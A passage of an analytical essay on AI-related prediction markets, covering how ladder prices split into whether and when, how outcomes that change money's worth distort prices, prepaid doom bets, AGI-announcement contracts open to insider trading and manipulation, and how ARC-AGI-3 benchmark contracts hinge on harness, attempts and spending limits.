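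Fan and colleagues treat the price for the last deadline in a ladder as the chance that the event happens by then. Dividing the price for an earlier deadline by this price gives the chance that the event happens by the earlier deadline, given that it happens by the last one. In the OpenAI ladder, the 15% for 2026 is the product of a 44% chance of an announcement before 2030 and a 34% chance that such an announcement would come in 2026. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the logarithmic score of the forecast splits exactly into one part for whether the event happens and one for when.

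They then compared each part with a forecast that lacked the relevant information. For the first part, this was the share of similar ladders in which the event had happened. For the second, it kept the market's overall probability but assumed the same chance each day. For the OpenAI ladder, this second forecast would keep the 44% total but assign about 11% to 2026, instead of 15%.

On an average day, prices added 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, where one bit is the gain from doubling the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Only about an eighth of the information concerned timing, and given the statistical uncertainty, the true figure could be zero. Nearly all the timing information came from days when the contract with the last deadline in the ladder cost at least 50 cents. When that contract cost less than 20 cents, prices predicted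 the date less accurately than assuming the same chance every day.

Traders also did much better on events with a known date. One day before the first report, the most heavily traded contract was priced at 50 cents or more for 56% of the unscheduled geopolitical events, but for all 51 central-bank decisions that Fan and colleagues used as a comparison. AI milestones can be tied to a scheduled event, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad held every summer, or to an unscheduled one, such as a company's announcement of AGI.

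Fan and colleagues studied no AI contracts, and many of their ladders had deadlines only days or weeks apart, so the fraction of an eighth may not apply here. But they found little information about timing in ladders on unscheduled events with a last price below 50 cents, and the OpenAI ladder meets both conditions. The 44% probably deserves more weight than how the ladder divides it among the years.

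The whole ladder is still better than a single contract for predicting whether something will happen soon. Fan and colleagues used both to predict events within the next seven days. When each method caught half of the events, 26.5% of the warnings from whole ladders were right, compared with 21.1% from single contracts.

### When the outcome changes what money is worth

If AI transforms the economy, a trader may end up far richer, unemployed or dead, and a dollar from a winning contract would be worth a different amount to the trader in each case. A model passing the Halden Test, by contrast, would leave most traders' finances unchanged.

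Let *m*(Y) be the worth of an extra dollar to the trader if the event happens, and *m*(N) its worth if it doesn't. Weight the possible gain and loss on a YES contract by these values, and buying at price π breaks even when *q* · *m*(Y) · (1 − π) = (1 − *q*) · *m*(N) · π, which gives

π = *q* · *m*(Y) / [*q* · *m*(Y) + (1 − *q*) · *m*(N)].

If the two values are equal, they cancel and the price is *q*. Otherwise the price can be far from the belief, even in a market where everyone agrees that the probability is 30%:

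| Worth of a dollar after YES, compared with NO | Price of YES at a 30% belief | A scenario that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $0.30 | A benchmark score that leaves traders' finances unchanged |
| Half | $0.18 | AI makes traders about twice as rich |
| Double | $0.46 | AI replaces traders' work and leaves them half as rich |
| Nothing | $0.00 | AI kills everyone, or money no longer buys anything |

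The second and third scenarios use the logarithmic utility from the previous section, under which an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person with twice the wealth.

A reader who sees only the price has to use the formula in reverse to infer what traders believe. A price of 30 cents is consistent with a belief of 46% if a dollar is worth half as much after YES as after NO, and with a belief of 18% if it is worth twice as much. Both types of trader may be in the same market, such as an investor with AI shares and a translator who buys YES as insurance against losing work. The reader can't infer beliefs from the price in the last row, which is zero whether traders put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%, because nobody can collect on YES.

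Some wagers on AI combine several of these cases. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that pays Karnofsky $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. One way he can win is if inflation-adjusted world output at least quadruples, in which case $5,000 would probably matter less to him than it does now. In a famine, it might matter a great deal. The terms of the bet alone don't show how likely he thinks either outcome is.

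### Paying the pessimist first

If money would be worthless after a contract resolves YES, the person betting on NO can pay the person betting on YES in advance. Caplan (2017), an economist who doubts that AI will destroy the world, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that it will. Yudkowsky can use the $100 in the meantime, and owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030.

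This bet is also a loan, so its terms don't reveal how likely Yudkowsky thinks doom is. Doubling the money in 13 years takes a real interest rate of about 5.5%, and Caplan regarded the deal mainly as a bet that real rates would stay below that. In a comment on the post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. If Yudkowsky had borrowed $100 elsewhere at a real rate of 2%, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and in either case only if the world survives. Believing in doom gives him a reason to borrow, but not a reason to prefer Caplan's terms to a cheaper loan.

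Yudkowsky wrote in another comment that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had noticed that Caplan always won his bets, and wanted him to bet that the world would survive.

Caplan's second bet of this kind is a much more expensive loan than his first. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Greg Colbourn $250 and is to receive $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030, less than four years later. The real interest rate is about 20% a year, so Colbourn too would have done better with an ordinary loan if he could get one at a lower rate. Colbourn had already made a larger bet, described in the post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. His opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and is to receive €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive.

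The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay. Readers of Caplan's first post pointed out that Yudkowsky might default, or that both men might forget the bet. The optimist could demand collateral, but the pessimist would then have to set aside the repayment and would lose most of the benefit of having the cash early. Prepaid bets therefore suit people who know each other's reputations. Strangers can't easily trade them, so they produce no continuously updated price.

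Bettors who trust each other can also avoid tying up money while they wait. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others agreed on the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real output per person is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a probability of 20%. The stakes rise with inflation, and nobody has to deposit anything.

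Without that last term, the sceptics would have had little reason to bet. If both sides had placed their stakes in an account without interest until early 2034, Moll's side would have locked up $4 for each $1 it could win. Even if it had been certain to win, it would have earned only about 3% a year.

The value of the bet's payout still depends on what a dollar is worth in a boom. If a dollar would be worth half as much to MacAskill's side after such growth, they should have accepted these odds only if they thought the chance of that growth was above 33%, rather than 20%. MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so the right adjustment for him depends on how useful such donations would be by then.

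### Chaining short markets together

Another proposal replaces one long contract with a series of one-year markets. The 2027 market pays the 2028 market's price at the end of 2027, the 2028 market pays the 2029 market's price a year later, and so on until a final market resolves on the event itself. A trader who thinks the price is wrong can take a position and collect the payout after one year.

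This works if the price moves towards the true chance each year. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance and the chain stands at 30 cents. If the next market opens at 40 cents, the trader earns a third in twelve months. But if other traders are still mistaken a year later, the next market also opens at 30 cents and the trader makes nothing. The only sure way to profit from knowing the true chance is to buy every link in the chain, including the last, which ties up money for as long as the original contract would have.

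The holder of an ordinary contract can already sell at any time. A chain adds a guaranteed exit at the market price, even when buyers are scarce. It also gives traders a reason to manipulate that price, because the price on the settlement date determines what everybody receives. This is a serious weakness in a market where $80 can move YES by 6 cents.

### Inferring the chance from interest rates

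Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed inferring the forecast from the bond market, which is far larger than any prediction market and needs no resolution criteria. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and those who expect to be dead by then also have little reason to save. In both cases lenders demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.

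A simple textbook formula puts the real rate at about

ρ + γ*g* + *x*,

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its worth as people get richer, and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 10% gives 11%, and so does growth of 2% with an 8% yearly chance of extinction. Good and bad outcomes can cancel out in the price of a bet, but here they push in the same direction.

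When Chow and colleagues wrote their paper, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Choosing between these explanations requires assuming something about whether markets are efficient, and the argument doesn't separate AI that brings prosperity from AI that brings disaster.

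The effect of transformative AI on interest rates also depends on how growth affects the people who save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". The economist Caleb Maresca has since built two models that point in opposite directions. In the first (Maresca, 2025), households compete to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives, and their beliefs about it could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. In the second, presented in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

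In the second result the real rate falls, whereas the simple formula predicts that nine more points of growth would raise it by nine points. A fall is plausible if people think the gains from AI are uncertain or will go mainly to others, since someone who fears losing a salary has good reason to hold safe bonds. Low real rates are therefore weak evidence that transformative AI is far off. Government borrowing can also raise real rates, so a rise would be weak evidence that transformative AI is near.

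## Choosing the event: what a company's announcement can stand for

Interest rates don't need resolution criteria, but they don't show which kind of AI lenders expect, or whether they expect any. A contract is more specific because it has to name an event, but the capability people care about is seldom an event that a resolver can check. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* lists "Will scaling get us all the way to AGI?" among questions worth forecasting, and notes that some of the listed questions are hard to resolve.

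Whoever writes the contract picks a proxy, a checkable event that stands for the capability. For AGI, a common proxy is a company's announcement that it has built AGI.

### What a proxy does to the price

Let P(C) be the probability that the capability exists by the deadline. Suppose the written event occurs with probability *h* if the capability exists and with probability *f* if it doesn't. The contract can then pay YES in two ways, with a total probability of

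P(YES) = P(C)*h* + (1 − P(C))*f*.

A company may build AGI without announcing it, or announce AGI without having built it. In either case, a resolver who follows the rules perfectly will declare an outcome that misleads anyone who cares about the capability. The arithmetic is the same as for resolver errors.

Solving for the capability gives

P(C) = (P(YES) − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

Suppose an announcement contract costs 30 cents, ignoring fees, waiting time and the other corrections. Anna thinks the company is cautious. If it has built AGI, she gives it a 50% chance of announcing so by the deadline, and if it hasn't, a 10% chance. For her, the price implies a (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 50% chance of the capability. Ben thinks the company is eager for publicity, and puts those two chances at 90% and 25%. For him, the same price implies a chance of 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%.

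| | Anna's cautious company | Ben's eager company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an announcement with the capability (*h*) | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of an announcement without it (*f*) | 10% | 25% |
| Chance of the capability at a price of 30 cents | 50% | 8% |
| Chance of the capability if the contract pays YES | 83% | 23% |
| Chance of the capability if the contract pays NO | 36% | 1% |

Anna and Ben would also disagree after the contract settled. If it paid YES, Ben would still think the company probably didn't have AGI, and if it paid NO, Anna would still think there was about a one-in-three chance that the company did.

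Nobody has a record of past AGI announcements from which to estimate *h* and *f*, so both are judgments that depend on the reader's definition of AGI. They also depend on the contract's deadline, since a company needs time to decide what to say about a system it has just built. The price should lie between *f* and *h*, which rules out some guesses. A reader who believes *f* is 25%, for example, can't also accept a price of 12 cents as a good forecast.

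An event that tracked the capability more closely would usually be harder to check. Imagine replacing the announcement with a panel of experts who decide whether AGI exists. The event is now the capability itself, so *h* is 1 and *f* is 0, but the panel will make more mistakes than somebody reading a press release. If *a* and *b* are again the resolver's rates of wrongful NO and wrongful YES, the capability raises the chance of a YES settlement by

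(*h* − *f*)(1 − *a* − *b*).

For an announcement with *h* at 70%, *f* at 10% and both resolver error rates at 2%, this is 0.60 × 0.96, or about 58 percentage points. For a panel that errs 20% of the time in each direction, it is 1 × 0.60, or 60 points. With these invented numbers, the two contracts are about equally informative about AGI.

An exchange would still much prefer the announcement. If the panel made errors, people who had lost money would complain and dispute the results. The announcement's shortcomings wouldn't show up in dispute statistics, because the contract would have settled correctly under its rules.

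### The wording of three contracts

Kalshi has used three different verbs for its contract on OpenAI. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) records that the exchange certified it on January 5, 2024 under the name "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" On Solflare, the title uses "achieve" and the rule uses "announces". The certified name shows most clearly how weak the event is. "Claim" and "announce" also differ in meaning, since an executive can claim something in passing, while an announcement suggests that the company meant to make one.

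| Contract | Who has to speak | What they have to announce | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI | that it has attained AGI | before 2027, 2028 and 2030 |
| Kalshi, any company | any public or private company, "officially" | that it has achieved AGI | several, the last before 2031 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or "an official representative" | that it has created an AGI | December 31, 2026 |

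The rule for Kalshi's second contract comes from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026). Admitting any company raises *h*, because a breakthrough at Google or Anthropic would count, but it may raise *f* even more, because an announcement from a two-person startup would count too. If 20 companies without AGI each had an independent 2% chance of announcing it anyway, the chance of at least one such announcement would be 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%.

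Polymarket's contract is the broadest about who may speak for OpenAI and what counts as evidence, since it also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gives the rules a C for clarity, partly because they don't specify which source prevails if official information and press reports conflict. It also reports that only approved accounts can propose an outcome, so a trader who thinks OpenAI has made the announcement can't start the resolution process just by posting a bond.

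None of these rule texts defines AGI, so a company can use any definition it likes. Two well-known speakers showed in 2026 how much freedom this gives.

### The statements of 2026

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI." According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026), Fridman had set an unusual test, asking when an AI could start a technology business and make it worth $1 billion. Huang said an AI could do so now, but pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the business to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

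Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI, so his remark couldn't settle either contract on that company. The contract that covers any company is a closer call, because he does speak for Nvidia. But "we" in his sentence more naturally means the industry or humanity than Nvidia, and an answer to a podcaster's hypothetical is unlikely to count as an official announcement.

Greg Brockman's remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 are a harder test. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. When reporters asked whether Astra could mark AGI's arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report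 that Siegler quotes.

The case for YES is that OpenAI's president said at the company's own press briefing that he believed it had reached AGI. The case for NO is that he presented this as his own opinion, hedged about which model it applied to, and did not make it official when directly invited to. The case for NO seems stronger under all three rules, because each requires an announcement. It is weakest under Polymarket's rule, where an announcement by an official representative is enough and a resolver could treat a run of headlines about the "AGI era" as a consensus of credible reporting.

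The same remarks would probably have settled a slightly differently worded contract the other way. A play-money market on Manifold, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, counted a claim by "a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman". Under the same rule for 2026, a holder of YES would have had a good case, even though Astra's abilities would have been the same.

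Three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI, having trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. The critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. For the contract on any company, it matters more that Huang was crediting a customer, OpenAI, rather than claiming AGI for Nvidia, and that OpenAI did not make the statement itself. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations by Huang but identifies only the one in March, so it is unclear what he said on the other occasion and whether it would have met any of the rules.

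| Statement | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company | Polymarket, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang in March: "we've achieved AGI" | No | Probably no | No |
| Brockman on September 3: a personal belief | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no, but the closest case |
| Huang on September 6: Astra is AGI | No | No | No |

These are readings of the rules, and the exchanges may have reached different decisions.

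### What the prices show

The snapshots of these contracts on other websites all predate the Astra launch, so it is unclear how far prices moved after September 3, whether anyone proposed or disputed an outcome on Polymarket, and whether Kalshi settled its contracts or left them open. Anyone who wants to use these prices as forecasts should check the status of the contracts first.

The earlier prices show that traders did not think Huang's first statement met the rules. On March 28, days after the podcast, Kalshi's contract on an announcement by any company before 2031 was still trading, at 62%. If traders had thought the statement qualified, they would have bought YES until it cost nearly $1.

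The same snapshot puts an announcement before April 1, 2028 at 51% and one before July 1, 2028 at 48%, even though a later deadline can't be less likely to be met than an earlier one. One of the figures may have come from an old trade. Either way, differences of a few points between these contracts mean little.

The gap between Kalshi's two contracts is larger. An announcement by OpenAI would satisfy both, so the price for any company should be at least as high as the price for OpenAI. For the deadline before 2030, the price for any company was 57% on March 28, and the price for OpenAI was 44% on April 3. Assuming the resolver applies both rules the same way, traders saw about a 13% chance that another company would announce AGI before 2030 and OpenAI would not.

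The tracking site Orrery showed YES at 19 cents on Polymarket on April 25. By June 3, the price had fallen to 12 cents. Part of that fall could reflect the approaching deadline. Trading was also thin, with only $6 changing hands in the 24 hours before Orrery's snapshot.

Share prices after Huang's September post don't show what investors thought of it. On the next trading day, Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that companies that depend on OpenAI were rising because Astra had made OpenAI the leading developer again. That would be a reason to buy their shares whether or not Astra was AGI.

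The economist Basil Halperin, one of the researchers behind the interest-rate argument, told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached the level of a well-educated adult, partly because a model had needed three hours of supervision to move his playlists from one music service to another. But he had used GPT-5.6, an older model, so his test is weak evidence about Astra. He also cited Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's finding that yields on long-term US government bonds typically dropped by slightly over 0.1 percentage points when a major model came out. On his theory, yields should rise when investors learn that AI will speed up growth.

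### A company that can settle its own contract

OpenAI can decide to announce AGI at any time, whereas a company can only try to make a model score 80% on the Halden Test. OpenAI can also settle the contracts by delaying its announcement. If it built AGI in November 2026 and announced it on January 4, 2027, the contracts with a 2026 deadline would pay NO.

OpenAI's incentives to announce AGI affect *h* and *f* even if its technology stays the same. Kahn recounts how OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft changed those incentives. A 2019 agreement made Microsoft the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's models up to, but not including, AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would reportedly decide when the company had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which made an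 early declaration harder to defend. By September 2026, according to Brockman, no contractual trigger remained. Values of *h* and *f* chosen in 2024 would have needed revision by then, even though Kalshi's question was still about an announcement.

In the comments on Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, one trader worried that executives might hint at AGI only to get out of a contract. The trader thought such a hint clearly shouldn't count, but that the rules would still allow a YES.

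Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can use without consequences. If so, *f* has risen. But Brockman's reluctance to formally declare AGI suggests that OpenAI still saw a downside to doing so. A company that expects ridicule or awkward questions from regulators may prefer hints, which are the hardest statements to use in resolving a contract.

The same problem affects contracts on ordinary products. Kalshi's *OAIHARDWARE* contract is about what type of device OpenAI will first release with the designer Jony Ive. The official sources for resolving it include ten news organizations, OpenAI, Ive, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman can influence what the device is, how OpenAI markets it, and what one of the official sources says about it.

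Core Principle 3 of US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Kalshi cited it in a 2024 filing about limits on traders' positions. As with other listing requirements, the exchange certifies its own compliance. The CFTC's record shows that Kalshi certified the OpenAI contract, but certification is not a finding by the CFTC that nobody could manipulate it. The record also includes a request for confidential treatment, so Kalshi's full reasoning may not be public.

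An exchange can argue that a company would never announce AGI just to win a bet. In June 2026 the offers on Polymarket's contract totaled about $9,000. Someone who spent $5,000 on YES at an average of 20 cents would hold 25,000 contracts and gain $20,000 from an announcement. For OpenAI, that gain is negligible compared with the effect the announcement would have on its customers, investors and lawsuits.

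The argument is weaker for individuals. An executive about to speak to reporters could find $20,000 tempting, and under Polymarket's rule may need only one unhedged sentence to win it. Kalshi's hardware terms set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per member, at which an exchange can start asking a trader about a position. That helps catch a large bet in one name, but not several small ones placed by friends. A thin market gives some protection because there is little to win, but that protection disappears if the contract becomes popular.

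Exchanges list many other contracts that one person can settle. In November 2026, while Nvidia was without a permanent chief executive, traders on Kalshi bet more than $330,000 on whether President Trump would publicly call for Jensen Huang's return. They put the chance at 20% before December and 38% before January. *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11%* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Trump then made such a call in a single social media post on a Sunday night, and both contracts paid YES. There is no sign that he knew or cared about the contracts.

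### Staff who know first

Far more people can know about an announcement in advance than can decide to make it. Engineers, press officers, lawyers and outside contractors may all learn a launch date days or weeks ahead, and any of them could open an account and trade on it.

In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes the suspicion that some traders had private information. The trades alone don't prove it, since people who follow AI closely can also guess release dates, and losing guesses attract no attention.

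By early June 2026, Fortune had reported insider trading charges involving a Google employee and a federal investigation into whether George Santos, a former member of Congress, had illegally bet against his own actions on Kalshi. The Santos case is the closer parallel to an AGI announcement, because a person who bets on his own conduct can change it to win the bet.

The Information described companies as scrambling to stop staff from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. It is unclear which AI laboratories have written rules against this, or whether those rules cover bets placed through a friend's account or on contracts about a competitor. A ban on employee betting also doesn't cover investors and business partners who hear about a launch early.

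### Whether insider trades improve the price

Some defenders of prediction markets would let insiders trade. They argue that the price is meant to inform people, so those with the best information should be the first to contribute it. If the accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 belonged to insiders, anyone watching the price could have learned about the release before OpenAI announced it. A ban keeps that information from the public and may favor people who are good at hiding their trades.

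The usual reply is that insiders profit at the expense of other traders, who will protect themselves. Suppose one trader in ten already knows whether an announcement is coming, and the rest think it has a 12% chance. Informed traders always take the winning side, and the others are equally likely to buy YES or NO. If the announcement is coming, the next trader buys YES with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it isn't, the probability is 0.45.

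Ben, who offers to trade with anyone, should therefore treat an order for YES as evidence that the announcement is coming. When somebody wants to buy from him, the chance of YES is

(0.12 × 0.55) / (0.12 × 0.55 + 0.88 × 0.45) = 14.3%.

He loses money on average if he sells YES for less than 14.3 cents. By the same reasoning, he should pay no more than 10 cents for it.

| Share of traders who know the outcome | Ben's price for buying YES | Ben's price for selling YES |
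|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 cents | 12.0 cents |
| One in ten | 10.0 cents | 14.3 cents |
| Three in ten | 6.8 cents | 20.2 cents |

If three in ten traders are insiders, the spread is about 13 cents, and a trader who concludes after a week of honest research that the chance is 18% has no reason to trade. The price then reflects what insiders know but less of what everyone else could have worked out. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much insiders trade. If they stay away, the remaining traders face wide spreads and the price reflects no inside information.

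Insiders may well not trade, or may know less than outsiders assume. Polymarket's contract on Nvidia's next chief executive drew more than $11 million. Huang's chance was about 11% on Sunday evening and 19% early on Monday, then jumped to 97% hours later when Nvidia confirmed that he was returning. Trump's public call for his return could by itself explain the small overnight rise. Even with so much money in the market, nobody who knew of the decision had moved the price far before the announcement.

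A rise in the contract's price is also hard to interpret for readers who want to know about AGI. Suppose Anna keeps *h* at 50% and *f* at 10%, and insiders push the price of the announcement contract to 60 cents. The formula gives (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10), or a 125% chance of the capability, which is impossible. The insiders have learned that a press briefing is coming, so the old values of *h* and *f* no longer apply. The higher price is a better forecast of what OpenAI will say, but Anna can't tell how much of the rise comes from a better model and how much from bolder marketing.

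The defense of insider trading, that it makes prices more accurate, fails if the trader controls the outcome. An executive who buys YES and then announces AGI to collect makes the price more accurate only by causing an announcement that might not otherwise have happened. Anyone who took the announcement as evidence of AGI would be worse informed than before.

An announcement contract is still useful to people who care about the announcement itself. While Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, declaring AGI could have cost Microsoft money even if the technology fell short, so a contract on the declaration would have been a reasonable hedge. A reader who wants a forecast of the capability needs an event that the company can't cause just by announcing it, such as a score on a test someone else runs.

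## Contracts on benchmark scores and leaderboards

A score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, even when somebody else runs the test. The sentence "a model scores 80% on the Halden Test by the end of 2027" leaves nine of these conditions open. Each row of the table gives two reasonable readings that settle the contract differently.

| What the rules must fix | A reading that pays YES | A reading that pays NO |
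|---|---|---|
| Version and subset | 82% on the 100 published problems | 76% on all 500 |
| Harness and tools | 83% when the model can run code | 71% when it can't |
| Number of attempts | 84% if the best of five answers counts | 75% on the first answer |
| Spending limit | 81% at $900 a problem | 74% at $10 a problem |
| Who runs the test | 82% in the developer's own test | 77% in a test by the benchmark's makers |
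| Whether the model must be public | 81% for a prototype inside the company | 78% for the version on sale |
| Date | A test on December 30, 2027 | Publication of the result on January 9, 2028 |
| Rounding | 80%, as the leaderboard displays it | 79.6%, or 398 problems out of 500 |
| Later corrections | 80.2% on the day of publication | 79.8% after the makers fix two wrong answers |

The harness is the software that sets a model's prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. In September 2026, the choice of harness determined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a middling score or a nearly perfect one.

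### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

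The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the tester divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1% for the level, and a model that doesn't finish the level scores zero. Later levels have more weight, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the human. A model that finished every level with about 8% more actions than the human baseline would score 85%.

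ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long conversations so that they fit in its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games (costs to the nearest $1,000):

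| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The argument about which harness is fair began before Astra. The March paper ruled out harnesses on the official leaderboard because a person can write strategies for the games into one, and the score then reflects human ingenuity instead of the model's. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official setup handicapped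 its models. The setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a game ran long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

OpenAI has a good case that the adapter is closer to what customers use, since ChatGPT has the same two features and neither feature contains advice about puzzle games. ARC Prize also has good reason to use a shared interface to compare companies, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores with separate labels.

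Readers who miss the labels can badly misread the scores. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

### An 85% contract under three sets of rules

Suppose an exchange had listed the contract "Will an AI score 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026?" Its rules could have defined the event in any of these ways:

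1. ARC Prize publishes a score of 85% or more on the semi-private games with the same minimal harness it uses for every model.
2. ARC Prize publishes a score of 85% or more on the semi-private games with any harness.
3. The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard shows a score of 85% or more.

The first contract resolves NO because Astra's best result with the Standard harness was 62.7%. The second resolves YES, and would have at any of the six levels of reasoning effort.

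The third could easily end in a dispute. Anna, who bought NO in April, would point to the March paper, which said the official leaderboard would not use a harness. Ben, who bought YES, would reply that ARC Prize ran the test itself and reports the result on its leaderboard. He could add that the paper's concern was with harnesses built for the games, and the adapter isn't one. Ben has the better argument under the contract's wording. But Anna would lose despite having read the rules and the paper carefully, because ARC Prize changed what it reports after she bought.

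### Which games, how many tries and how much money

A contract can also be ambiguous about which set of games it covers. The ARC-AGI-3 paper uses "private set" for the semi-private and fully private games together. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games. The fully private games are for the competition, which Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). A contract on "85% on the private set" could therefore resolve either way in December 2026. Public games add another ambiguity. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them with the official harness but only 7.8% on the official leaderboard, so the outcome of a contract with a 10% threshold would depend on which score it used.

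"Human level" is an even less reliable threshold. The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, listed humans at 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues, based on the technical paper, that the figure should be about 53%. On ARC-AGI-3, a score of 100% means matching the human baseline on every level, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% is above that estimated average but below the 100% baseline.

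The number of attempts matters because a model can give different answers to the same question. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, the probability that it succeeds at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and the probability that it succeeds all five times is 0.6⁵, or 8%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions grouped into families of four. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% if one success in four was enough. If all four answers had to be right, they averaged 85.8%. The claim "A model scores 90%" would be true of these five models by the first two measures but false of their average by the third.

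A spending limit can also determine how a contract resolves. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark at an estimated $200 a task and 88% at $20,000 a task. With an 85% threshold, only the more expensive run would have resolved the contract YES. Astra's results had the opposite pattern, since a limit of $20,000 per run would have excluded every Standard run but allowed the adapter run that scored 99.9%.

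ARC Prize's testing policy caps a single run at $10,000, and all twelve Astra runs cost more. If a contract required a score "under ARC Prize's testing policy", a holder of NO could argue that none of the twelve counted, even though ARC Prize had published them all.

### Whose test and whose model

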